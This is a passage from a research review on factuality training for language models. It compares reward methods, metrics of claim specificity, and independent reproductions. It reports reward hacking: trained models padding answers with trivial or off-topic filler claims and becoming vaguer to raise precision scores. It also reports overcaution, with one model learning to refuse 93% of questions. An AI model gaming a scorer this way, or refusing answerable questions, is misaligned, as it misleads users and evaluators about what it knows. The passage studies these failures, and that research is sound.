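The two teams also found different effects from all-or-nothing rewards. Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward, with 1 for precision above 0.5, and the answers still got worse. They also had their own verifier rate answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in the styles that the verifier scored higher. They conclude that a reward has to be both binary and based on the answer as a whole. The Peking–Xiaomi team replaced its all-or-nothing term with the share of supported claims and found slightly higher claim accuracy but little difference in the share of error-free answers. It did not report whether the answers became more general, which was the main problem other studies found with rewarding the share of supported claims.

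### Counting the supported claims that disappeared

Multiplying the average number of claims by the share supported gives the average number of supported claims per answer. The Peking–Xiaomi paper doesn't report this figure, but calculating it allows a comparison with the biographies from Binary RAR. The table covers the answer-only versions, and its last column shows the fall in supported claims as a share of the fall in all claims.

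| Model and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 10.8 (−47%) | 2.3 → 0.4 (−81%) | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 4.2 (−41%) | 1.4 → 0.3 (−76%) | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 4.8 → 2.7 (−43%) | 11.8 → 2.5 (−79%) | 18% |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.4 (−27%) | 3.6 → 1.5 (−58%) | 72% |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.9 (−51%) | 2.1 → 0.3 (−86%) | 77% |
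| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 (−17%) | 15.9 → 6.5 (−59%) | 6% |
| Binary RAR, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 (−2%) | 21.2 → 5.0 (−76%) | 1% |

About five in six of the claims that Qwen3-4B lost on LongFact were supported, compared with fewer than one in five on FActScore and almost none in Binary RAR's biographies. Going by the last column alone, the same model's answers under the same reward look evasive on LongFact and fairly selective on FActScore.

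Judging by the percentages in brackets, however, Qwen3-4B was about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones on all three tests. It removed between 76% and 81% of its unsupported claims and between 41% and 47% of its supported ones. The last column varies so much because nearly 90% of the model's LongFact claims were supported before training, compared with 29% on FActScore. If it had deleted LongFact claims at random, about 90% of the deleted claims would have been supported, and the actual share was only slightly lower. Within the Peking–Xiaomi study, then, the starting model's precision explains most of the difference between tests.

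Whether the shorter answers were better depends on how much a reader minds errors. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's answers lost about five supported claims for each unsupported one removed. Most readers would be worse off, though someone asking about drug interactions might accept the loss. On FActScore, the answers lost more than four unsupported claims for each supported one. Few readers would prefer the longer biographies, although nearly half of the claims in the shorter ones were still unsupported. The Peking–Xiaomi team's complaint is well founded for subjects on which the model was already accurate, but much weaker for the obscure people in the biographies.

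Qwen3-4B on FActScore and Binary RAR's model on biographies both began with about 29% of their claims supported, and both removed more than three quarters of the unsupported ones. But Qwen3-4B lost 43% of its supported claims, while Binary RAR's model lost 2%. Starting precision therefore does not explain the gap between the two studies. If the counts are comparable, Binary RAR's model was better at choosing which claims to drop.

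Several differences could be responsible. Binary RAR had a KL penalty, and it did not penalize true claims that were missing from the retrieved documents. The biography counts also appear to come from the 8B model, which may be better than a 4B model at judging its own knowledge. Refusals could also explain part of the loss. If Qwen3-4B refused 30% of the biographies, and those biographies would otherwise have had an average number of supported claims, refusals would account for 1.4 of the 2.1 it lost. Their actual contribution is probably smaller, because a model is more likely to refuse when it knows little. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

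Even within the Peking–Xiaomi study, one result counts against the charge that the models were simply being evasive. When Qwen3-4B also had to submit a summary of its reasoning, its supported claims on FActScore rose from 4.8 to 6.1 while its unsupported claims fell from 11.8 to 1.9. This result calls for some caution because it depends on a claim accuracy of 75.7%, far above the answer-only version's 52.2%, although both versions had the same share of error-free answers. With only 100 prompts, a few long, accurate biographies could explain the gap. For MiMo-7B, adding the summary lowered claim accuracy. On LongFact, the version with summaries still lost about 30% of its supported claims.

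### How far the counts can settle it

The two teams split and checked claims differently. The Binary RAR team instructed its extractor to find as many fine-grained claims as possible, and to extract the underlying fact from statements with hedges such as "may be". This produces larger counts and means that a doubtful claim is still checked when the model hedges it. A finer split should not change the percentages much if it affects supported and unsupported claims alike. Different standards of evidence can change them a lot, as Amatya and colleagues found when they checked the same biographies against web search and against Wikipedia.

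An unsupported claim can also be true. This matters most for the Binary RAR biographies, which lost about 16 unsupported claims on average. If a fifth of those were true facts that the checker could not confirm, the biographies lost more than three true claims each, rather than 0.2. The counts are also net figures, so they would show no loss if a model replaced three specific supported claims with three general ones.

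An independent rerun gives less support for selectivity. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), from Peking University and Microsoft, includes Binary RAR as a baseline. The researchers trained four models with Binary RAR and, separately, with a reward based on VeriScore precision, then measured F1@K on five sets of prompts.

| Model | Before | Binary RAR | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
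| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

The two rewards did about equally well on every model, and neither helped the smaller Qwen models. On biographies, Qwen3-8B scored 40.1 after training with Binary RAR, compared with 39.9 before. The original claim counts imply a much larger gain. With K at 26, the value Song and colleagues used for biographies, going from 8.8 supported claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 raises F1 from about 0.31 to 0.43. In the rerun, either training changed the model very little, or the model lost enough supported claims to cancel the gain in precision. These possibilities can't be distinguished from F1 alone. The rerun may also have used different settings from the original, and the researchers who ran it had a competing method to promote.

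That competing method is a better example of uncertainty making a model's answers shorter. The researchers used VeriScore to check each step of a model's written reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revised the final answer to remove or weaken whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding anything new. They trained the model to produce both the labels and the revised answer. Qwen3-8B's answers became 63% shorter, yet its average F1, which penalises missing claims, rose by 3 to 5 points, depending on the version.

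The researchers also checked that the labels controlled the length of the answers. Answers got shorter when they randomly changed labels from reliable to unreliable, and longer when they did the reverse. A model trained only on whole-answer verdicts might also be using its confidence in each claim, but we can't tell from claim counts. It would be harder to run the same test on a model trained with an all-or-nothing reward, because it has no labels to change.

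F1 doesn't measure the specificity lost when GPT-5 weakens a claim instead of removing it. In a comparison on chatbot questions, the method won most of the time on fluency, coherence and accuracy, but none of these criteria covers whether the shorter answer gave the reader enough information.

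## 2024 to 2026: measuring how much a claim says

Claim counts give "Francis Crick was a scientist" the same weight as "Francis Crick shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine", although the second is much more informative. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure the difference. One wanted to stop models from inflating their scores with empty claims. The others deliberately make claims vaguer when a model is unsure of the details, and need to know how much information is left.

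### Discounting obvious and repeated claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model can raise its factual precision without telling the reader more. It can state what is obvious about any subject of that kind, such as that Joe Biden is a human, or it can repeat its safest claim in different words.

To test how well this works, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and the much weaker GPT-2 to write such text about people. For the uninformative style, they trained the models on statements that a person exists, has a name and can breathe. For the repetitive style, they used texts that repeat a single fact up to about 20 times, such as that someone is a photographer from Japan.

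On FActScore, Mistral scored 83.0% with uninformative biographies, 78.0% with repetitive ones and 54.0% with ordinary ones. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with uninformative biographies but only 35.4% with repetitive ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model has to know something about a person before it can repeat it.

Their remedy, Core, runs between the claim extractor and the checker and decides which claims to check.

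1. It weights each claim by how surprising it is. The user first lists some "bleached" claims, which are true of almost any subject of the relevant kind. The list for biographies has nine, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A language model estimates how probable claim c is given each bleached claim h, and the weight is the smallest value of −log P(c | h). A claim that follows from any bleached claim therefore has a weight near zero. Core then subtracts a small constant, so the weights of obvious claims become negative.
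2. A classifier compares every pair of claims and records whether one entails the other.
3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. A minimum share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, because extractors sometimes add things that the text did not say.

The checker then verifies only the chosen claims, and precision is the share of these that it finds supported.

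Suppose an answer about Mary I yields the six claims below. The probabilities are invented, and the small constant is 0.05.

| Claim | Probability | Weight | True? | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary I was a person | 0.99 | −0.04 | Yes | No |
| Mary I was a queen | 0.01 | 4.56 | Yes | No |
| Mary I was queen of England | 0.001 | 6.86 | Yes | No |
| Mary I reigned over England as its queen | 0.001 | 6.86 | Yes | No |
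| Mary I became queen of England in 1553 | 0.0001 | 9.16 | Yes | Yes |
| Mary I married Philip of Spain in 1556 | 0.0001 | 9.16 | No | Yes |

Ordinary precision is 5/6, or 83%. Core drops the first claim because its weight is negative. The next four claims are all about Mary being queen, and Core keeps only the one with the date because it entails the other three. The false claim about her marriage also remains, so precision under Core is 1/2.

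The weights matter most when a claim implies weaker ones. An extractor might produce four claims from a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, ranging from "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" to "was a pilot". Core can keep only one, and the weights make it keep the first. If the year were wrong, the three weaker claims could no longer offset the error.

Core can also stop a model from covering every possibility. Suppose a model has no information about how a coin landed and outputs two claims, that it landed heads and that it landed tails. Exactly one is right, so ordinary precision is 50%. If the extractor also produces the combined claim, "the coin landed heads and tails", Core selects it over the two parts whenever its probability is lower than the product of theirs. The score is then 0 because the combined claim is false.

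The table shows precision without and with Core for texts from the Mistral models. The underlying checker was SAFE for the medical questions and FActScore for everything else.

| Subject | Ordinary text | Uninformative text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Culture and entertainment | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
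| Geography | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medical questions | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

The score for ordinary text fell only slightly, except on the medical questions, where it fell by 12 points. Ordinary medical answers presumably contain more general or repeated statements, which had been raising their precision. The score for GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%.

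In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims and added sentences from the models trained to write empty text. With ten or fewer added sentences, a corrupted biography could score higher than the original on FActScore, but this never happened with Core.

However, the weights only determine which claims Core sends to the checker. Each selected claim counts as one, whatever its weight. If the answer about Mary said "Mary I was married" instead of giving the wrong year, the new claim might have a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.64. Core would still select it, since it neither entails nor follows from the claim about 1553, and precision would rise from 50% to 100%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core keeps even an uninformative claim if it doesn't conflict with a better one. Core removes trivial and repeated claims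 but doesn't penalize a model for writing "in the 1550s" where it could have written "in July 1553".

Core also counts some filler as informative, such as "The Thames runs through London", because it does not follow from Mary's being a person. Core has an optional relevance check for such cases. The adversarial models also only imitated examples of empty text. A model trained against Core itself would probably learn to make claims just informative enough to be counted.

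### Widening an answer until it is reliable

Conformal Linguistic Calibration (Jiang et al., 2025), which shares three authors with Core, deliberately makes a model's answers vaguer until they are correct as often as the user requires. It treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and makes the claim vaguer by enlarging that set.

The method begins by sampling 100 answers from the model to the same question. Suppose the question is when a minor politician was born, and 45 answers give 1931, 20 give 1932, 15 give 1934, and the rest are scattered over other decades. The method builds a set from the most common answer and those closest to it in meaning, even if others are more frequent, because similar answers are easier to describe together. A language model then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the rest. If the set has to cover 60 of the 100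 answers, the claim might be "in 1931 or 1932". If it has to cover 80, the claim might be "in the early 1930s". If 95 answers agree, the claim stays specific at either setting.

Jiang and colleagues choose the setting using questions with known answers. For each possible setting, they test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the user's limit, and they keep only settings for which they can reject it. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the error rate on similar questions will stay within the limit.

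They tested the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two sets of questions: SimpleQA, which has short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and 4,289 real Google searches from Natural Questions. They used half of each set for calibration and half for testing. On both sets, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range.

They also report that a small model with this method was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2%. That comparison means little, because they changed the grading so that an answer could not fail for being too general. They told the grader to accept "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, so any model can reach 100% by being vague enough.

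The better evidence is that the method made claims vaguer where the model was less certain. When Jiang and colleagues instead prompted the same model to be less specific, it often replaced names with "someone", regardless of how certain it was. Models do not automatically match their vagueness to their uncertainty, and a reward that only favours vagueness is unlikely to make them do so.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 3,800 of the rewritten claims and had it rewrite claims from biographies at four levels of required confidence. In their examples, it left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" at the second level. At the third, it replaced the date with the uninformative phrase "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

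### Replacing details instead of deleting them

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to long answers. Binary RAR appears to teach a model to delete uncertain claims, and the paper's method, Selective Abstraction, is an alternative to deleting them.

The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 100. For every claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of weaker versions, such as "born in Warsaw, Poland", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and scores these too. The method keeps the most specific version that reaches the threshold and drops the claim if none does. The model then turns the remaining claims into continuous text. In a manual check of 582 weakening steps, 96% produced a claim that was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

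To measure the information in a claim, Goren and colleagues ask how many things of the same kind fit it. If there are N people and N_c of them fit the claim c, its information is

I(c) = 1 − log N_c / log N

A claim that fits everyone scores 0, and one that fits a single person scores 1. The counts come from Wikidata, a public database that lists 12,352,844 people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Three people shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in medicine, so the claim that Crick won it scores 0.93. If half a million people in the database were scientists, "was a scientist" would score 0.20.

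The formula is equivalent to log(N/N_c) / log N, where N_c/N is the probability that a randomly chosen person fits the claim. Like Core's weight, the score is based on the negative logarithm of a probability, but Goren and colleagues add up the scores, so a vaguer claim contributes less to the total. They define coverage as the information in the edited answer divided by the information in the original, and risk as the share of claims for which an automated search of Wikipedia finds no support.

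Selective Abstraction was tested with five models on 183 biographies and 76 prompts from LongFact. Raising the confidence threshold lowers both risk and coverage, which traces out a curve. The area under the curve is smaller when an answer has fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, weakening them reduced the area by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for LongFact. The largest reduction, 35.6%, was for biographies from GPT-5.2. Selective Abstraction improved by only 7% to 8% on average over another baseline, which let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of weaker versions.

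A biography of the film director George Cukor became better supported but vaguer as the threshold rose. In the original, written by the open model gpt-oss-20b, 69.8% of the claims had no support. With the threshold at 75, this share fell to 38.2%, coverage fell to 68.2%, and Cukor's date of birth became "the 1890s". With the threshold at 98, only 16.7% of claims lacked support, but coverage was 17.9% and the text included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

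The revised biography looks just like the generic text that a precision-only reward encourages, but the original was mostly wrong, so much of what it lost was misinformation. Coverage counts the information in false claims as well as true ones, so removing an invented date lowers it just as removing a correct one would.

Goren and colleagues therefore also asked whether the edited answers were more useful. Three instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answer had been edited. They preferred the edited answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with their majority verdict on 25.

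The result depended heavily on the model. The edited answer won 18 comparisons and lost none for gpt-oss-120b, but won 3 and lost 12 for GPT-5.2. Goren and colleagues suggest that in many of those losses the two versions were about equally correct, so the edit had removed details without removing errors. An accurate model has less to gain from vaguer answers, just as the Peking–Xiaomi models had less to gain from shorter answers on subjects they already handled well.

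The information measure is approximate. Goren and colleagues compared its values for 500 claims with estimates from an AI agent that could search the web. The two correlated at about 0.75, and the average error was 0.135, slightly more than the difference between "born in London" and "born in England". Errors of this size may average out over many long answers, but they make the measure unreliable for a single claim.

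It would also be unsafe as a reward by itself, because a model rewarded for total information could keep adding specific but irrelevant claims. Very few of the world's rivers run through London, so "The Thames runs through London" would score highly as a claim about a river, even in an answer about Mary I. This hardly matters in Selective Abstraction, where the model is only meant to weaken or remove what it has already written.

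### Separating lost detail from lost errors

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, measure support and specificity separately and together. Their system edits a finished answer claim by claim, either keeping the claim (specificity weight 1), replacing it with one coarser version (0.6) or omitting it (0).

- Support precision is the share of the remaining claims that the evidence supports.
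- Specificity retention is the sum of the weights divided by the original number of claims.
- Supported specificity is the same sum, but only over claims that the evidence supports.
- Utility is supported specificity minus a penalty of 1 for each unsupported claim that remains, again divided by the original number of claims.

Suppose an answer has ten claims and seven are supported. Its support precision and supported specificity are both 0.70, its retention is 1 and its utility is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The system then keeps five claims, all supported, makes three less specific, two of which are supported, and omits two. Support precision rises to 7/8, or 0.875. Retention falls to 0.68 and supported specificity to 0.62, so the edit removed some true detail. Utility still rises to 0.52, so by this measure the edit was worthwhile.

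The main test used all 2,280 LongFact prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, which contained 11,705 claims. The table compares ways of editing these answers, including two versions of the system. The "fixed thresholds" version uses preset cut-offs for how well the evidence must appear to support a claim. The "calibrated thresholds" version sets the cut-offs on separate data to maximise utility while keeping a cautious estimate of the share of unsupported claims below 10%.

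| Method | Support precision | Specificity retention | Supported specificity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Refusing whole answers | 98.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 0.607 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.902 |
| Fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0.852 |
| Calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% | 0.913 |
| Perfect knowledge of support | 100% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

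The fixed thresholds have the highest precision of any row except the last, which no real system could achieve. But the published totals imply that they made about 2,100 claims coarser and removed another 757, when only about 900 claims were unsupported to begin with. The calibrated version made about 260 coarser and removed 620. Its precision was 0.7 points lower, but it kept 6.8 points more supported specificity.

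In a smaller trial on 140 LongFact prompts, the fixed thresholds did even more harm. Specificity retention was 59%, which implies that the system had made about nine in ten claims less specific. Calibration raised retention to 94% and lowered precision only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Two trials on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, gave similar results.

The advantage over deletion was only 0.011 in utility in the main test. One reason is that the evidence often didn't support the coarser claim either. The figures for perfect knowledge imply that only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims had a supported coarser version, so omitting the rest was the best choice available. Goren and colleagues found a larger advantage over deletion, but their models could try several weaker versions of each claim, and most of those models were also less accurate.

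Although Huang and colleagues designed utility to evaluate edits, it also shows how a reward could permit vagueness without always paying for it. Let p be the probability that the specific claim is supported and q the probability that its coarser version is. The specific claim has an expected utility of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and the coarser one has 0.6q − (1 − q), or 1.6q − 1. The specific claim is therefore better if

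p > 0.8q

A model that is 97% sure of the month and 99% sure of the decade should give the month, since 0.97 is well above the cut-off of 0.79. A precision-only reward favours the decade. In the earlier example of the politician with ten claims, if each claim's coarser version has a 0.95 chance of being supported, the cut-off is 0.76. The model should then weaken the five claims with probabilities of 0.70 or less and keep the other five.

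This formula's weakness is its fixed weight of 0.6. "Became queen in 1553" and "was alive in the sixteenth century" would both earn 0.6 as coarser versions of "became queen in July 1553". A model trained on the formula would do best to choose the vaguer one, because it is at least as likely to be supported. Weighting the coarser claim by how much information it keeps would avoid this, but would introduce the errors of the information measure.

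### When a vaguer claim is justified

The three projects on deliberate vagueness use different methods, but all treat a less specific claim as right when the evidence supports no more. If a model has only enough information to place someone's birth in the 1930s, giving the decade is better than guessing a date or saying nothing. Goren and colleagues give an example from the 2023 debut of Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. That was wrong by nearly two decades. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true and still worth making.

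A vague claim is justified if the model could not reliably have supported a more specific one. Readers can't tell this from the wording alone. A model might write "Mary I became queen in the 1550s" because it can't reliably give a more precise date, or because it has learned to leave out a month it could reliably give. In the second case, the vaguer claim gives the reader less information and avoids very little risk of error.

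One way to apply the test is to ask the model for the missing detail many times and check the answers. If 95 of 100 replies say that Mary became queen in July 1553, the model had no good reason to write "in the 1550s", but it did have one if the replies are spread over several years. Asking the starting model as well helps in case training has made the new model reluctant to give details even on request. Li and colleagues already collect similar data for their reward, as a checklist of correct facts that the starting model can state about each question.

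Whether a detail counts as reliable depends on how much an error would harm the reader. In an answer based on a document, it depends instead on whether the document supports the detail. In Roit and colleagues' summaries, replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth" was justified because the raters had found that the article didn't support the more specific version.

Selective Abstraction and the calibrated thresholds leave a claim unchanged once confidence or support is high enough, whereas a precision-only reward can still be higher for a vaguer version.

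Huang and colleagues warn that weakening claims could "make weak systems appear trustworthy through vagueness alone", and recommend reporting support precision, retained specificity and supported specificity together. Someone who saw only that Cukor's biography had gone from 30% to 83% supported might conclude that the model knew his life well. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has made an answer less specific, and caution against treating such an answer as independently verified.

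Jiang and colleagues used Core to evaluate a trained model, scoring their claim rewriter only on claims that passed Core's filter, but they did not include Core in the training objective. Studies that trained models online against claim checkers mainly report the share of supported claims, the number of claims, benchmark scores and judges' preferences. None of these results directly shows whether individual claims became less specific, or whether any loss of specificity was justified.

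It is unknown, for example, how many of the supported claims that Meta's precision-only model gained would pass Core's filter. It is also unknown whether the correct claims in Binary RAR's biographies are as informative as those from before training, or whether the VeriScore-trained model that replaced details with trivially true statements could still have given those details.

Researchers who have kept the models' answers could settle part of this without new training. They could run Core on answers from before and after training, or add up the information in the supported claims. They would also need the models to find out whether the vagueness was justified, because they would have to prompt them for the details missing from their answers.

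## 2026: published methods retrained and compared under one evaluation

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own methods, each with its own prompts, checker and starting model. Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers. Four papers used VeriScore to measure the precision of biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote before any factuality training. Chen and colleagues report 26%, Amatya and colleagues 35%, *Only Say What You Know* 41%, and Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, 46%. That 20-point spread is nearly as large as the 21-point gain on biographies that Chen and colleagues report for Meta's method.

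### Five methods on one starting model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues released what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five such methods. FLAME and FactAlign tune a model on responses that a claim checker has ranked or labelled. Meta's method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, trains online. They used its released settings, which reward smoothed precision and relevance but give the detail term a weight of zero.

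The other two methods come from work on short questions with known answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reasoning model for correct answers and for supported facts in its written reasoning. *FAITH* (2026) samples several answers to each training question, estimates from their agreement whether the model knows the answer, and adds this estimate to the prompt.

Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. For long answers, they used biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions, and checked the claims with VeriScore. An answer without claims got a precision of 0. The table shows averages per answer.

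| Model | Biographies: claims | Supported | Precision | Alpaca-Fact: claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 29.4 | 19.9 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 26.6 | 18.2 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.1 | 18.1 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 33.1 | 20.8 | 58.2% |
| Meta's method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 25.4 | 17.6 | 62.4% |
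| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1% |

None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model. Meta's method had the highest F1@K on both sets, but its only statistically significant gain was 0.017 on biographies, after irrelevant claims were removed. That gain is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

### Shorter answers without better precision

FLAME and Meta's method both made the model say less. FLAME cut an average of 1.4 supported claims and 2.7 unsupported ones from each biography. Meta's method cut 1.9 supported claims but only 0.3 unsupported ones, so it did not make the model more selective.

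The factuality reward is unlikely to have caused this directly. Both methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, and after that stage each model's biographies already had only about 10.3 supported claims. Later training changed this figure by at most 0.3. Precision may still have contributed in Meta's method, which selects its fine-tuning examples for high precision.

In the most extreme case, FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to 3. They have the highest precision in the table, but their recall is 1.9%, compared with 47.2% for the untrained model. Again, the shrinkage came from supervised fine-tuning, which used the short reference answers of trivia datasets as targets. The length stayed at 3 words after reinforcement learning. FAITH therefore shows that precision can be a very misleading measure, but it does not show that a precision reward makes answers short.

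On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision is 10.1% because empty answers score 0. Without them it would be 78.1%, the highest of any model. Together, the two figures imply that only about one answer in eight made any claims.

### Refusals

Amatya and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of short questions, 1,000 from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The table gives shares of all questions. FactAlign and KnowRL stayed close to the untrained model on both sets.

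| Model | SimpleQA: correct | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| Meta's method | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

On SimpleQA, FLAME's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, which Amatya and colleagues attribute to the model declining more often. This was still an improvement, since the model gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer correct ones.

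Meta's method made the model worse at choosing which questions to decline. On SimpleQA, where the untrained model knew very little, the trained one attempted far more questions and got most of them wrong. On TruthfulQA, it declined more than three times as often and lost about five correct answers for every two wrong ones it avoided. The model already behaved almost identically after supervised fine-tuning, so online training didn't cause these changes.

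Caution does not explain FAITH's one-word answers, because the model attempted every SimpleQA question even though it was meant to refuse when it lacked knowledge. On FAITH's own test sets, the model almost never refused, although the method's estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown.

### What a refusal is worth

Amatya and colleagues saw the clearest drift towards refusal when they tested KnowRL in its original setting, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They gave 500 SimpleQA questions to the trained model released by the KnowRL team. It declined 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for its starting model.

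Ren and colleagues calculate SimpleQA accuracy only over the questions a model attempts, and report a rise from 1.92% to 4.56%. In the rerun, accuracy rose by a similar amount, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Counting refusals in other ways gives very different results for the same answers.

| How refusals count | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.0% | 5.7% |
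| As wrong answers | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| As correct answers | 12.0% | 93.4% |

Most people would probably prefer the trained model on these questions, because it gave 33 wrong answers and the starting model gave about 440. But the test cannot show that the trained model recognises what it knows. It answered 35 questions and got two right. If the starting model had declined questions at random until only 35 remained, it would have got about one right, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

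KnowRL's reward helps to explain the refusals. In the June 2025 version, a correct answer scores 2 points and an incorrect one scores −1. An incorrect answer can regain up to 1 point in proportion to the number of supported facts in the model's reasoning, reaching the full point at 15 facts. The version that Amatya and colleagues reproduced also gives 1 point for an explicit refusal.

If the model has probability p of answering correctly and earns no credit for its reasoning, an attempt is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. Refusing is better whenever p is below 2/3. Even if every wrong answer came with 15 supported facts, an attempt would be worth only 2p, and refusing would still be better whenever p is below 1/2. On questions like those in SimpleQA, a small model should almost always refuse.

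Whether a model learns to refuse depends on how it is trained. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five runs, the refusal rate reached 97–100% in the final fifth of training. Those runs either skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the rate in the paper. In the fifth run, which used the fine-tuning and the lower learning rate, the refusal rate stayed at about 0.2% for all 150 steps. The reward still favoured refusing, so the refusal rate might have risen in a longer run.

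### How much of the filler was new

Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. Every method that answered at length included at least one filler claim in between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies. They single out Meta's method because its reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer.

For example, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it might have no information on him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for smoothed precision. Only admitting ignorance would have scored 0, since that contains no supported claim, and a relevance term worth at most 0.1 is too small to make up the difference. Other answers changed the subject from a humorist called Shaolin to the Shaolin Temple, and from Rangi Te Kanawa to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

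An incentive to add filler doesn't show that training caused drift, because the untrained model may have written just as much filler. For a comparison of the two, the filler per answer can be calculated from the published figures by subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims. The table also shows how far precision falls when irrelevant claims no longer count as supported.

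| Model | Biographies: filler claims | Share of supported | Fall in precision | Alpaca-Fact: filler claims | Share of supported | Fall in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 | 12% | 6.8 points | 4.0 | 20% | 12.7 points |
| FLAME | 0.9 | 8% | 4.4 points | 3.7 | 20% | 12.1 points |
| FactAlign | 1.3 | 11% | 5.9 points | 3.7 | 20% | 11.4 points |
| KnowRL | 1.3 | 12% | 4.4 points | 3.9 | 19% | 11.1 points |
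| Meta's method | 1.1 | 11% | 4.1 points | 4.4 | 25% | 15.3 points |

On biographies, the untrained model lost the most precision and produced filler most often (in 223 biographies). Meta's method lost the least precision and produced filler least often (in 178, or 36%). The biographies therefore provide no evidence that training increased filler, although the examples of reward hacking come from them.

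Results on Alpaca-Fact weakly suggest that Meta's method increases filler. Its answers had four fewer claims than the untrained model's but slightly more filler. An earlier run without the relevance term produced even more filler, at 4.8 claims per answer. This pattern fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of why they needed the term, but the differences are small and each figure comes from a single training run.

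The filter's labels are also too unreliable to settle a difference of this size. Two researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the claims the filter had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant. They were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so even 55% may be too high. If the same rate held for the filler in the table, the increase on Alpaca-Fact would shrink from 0.4 claims to about 0.2.

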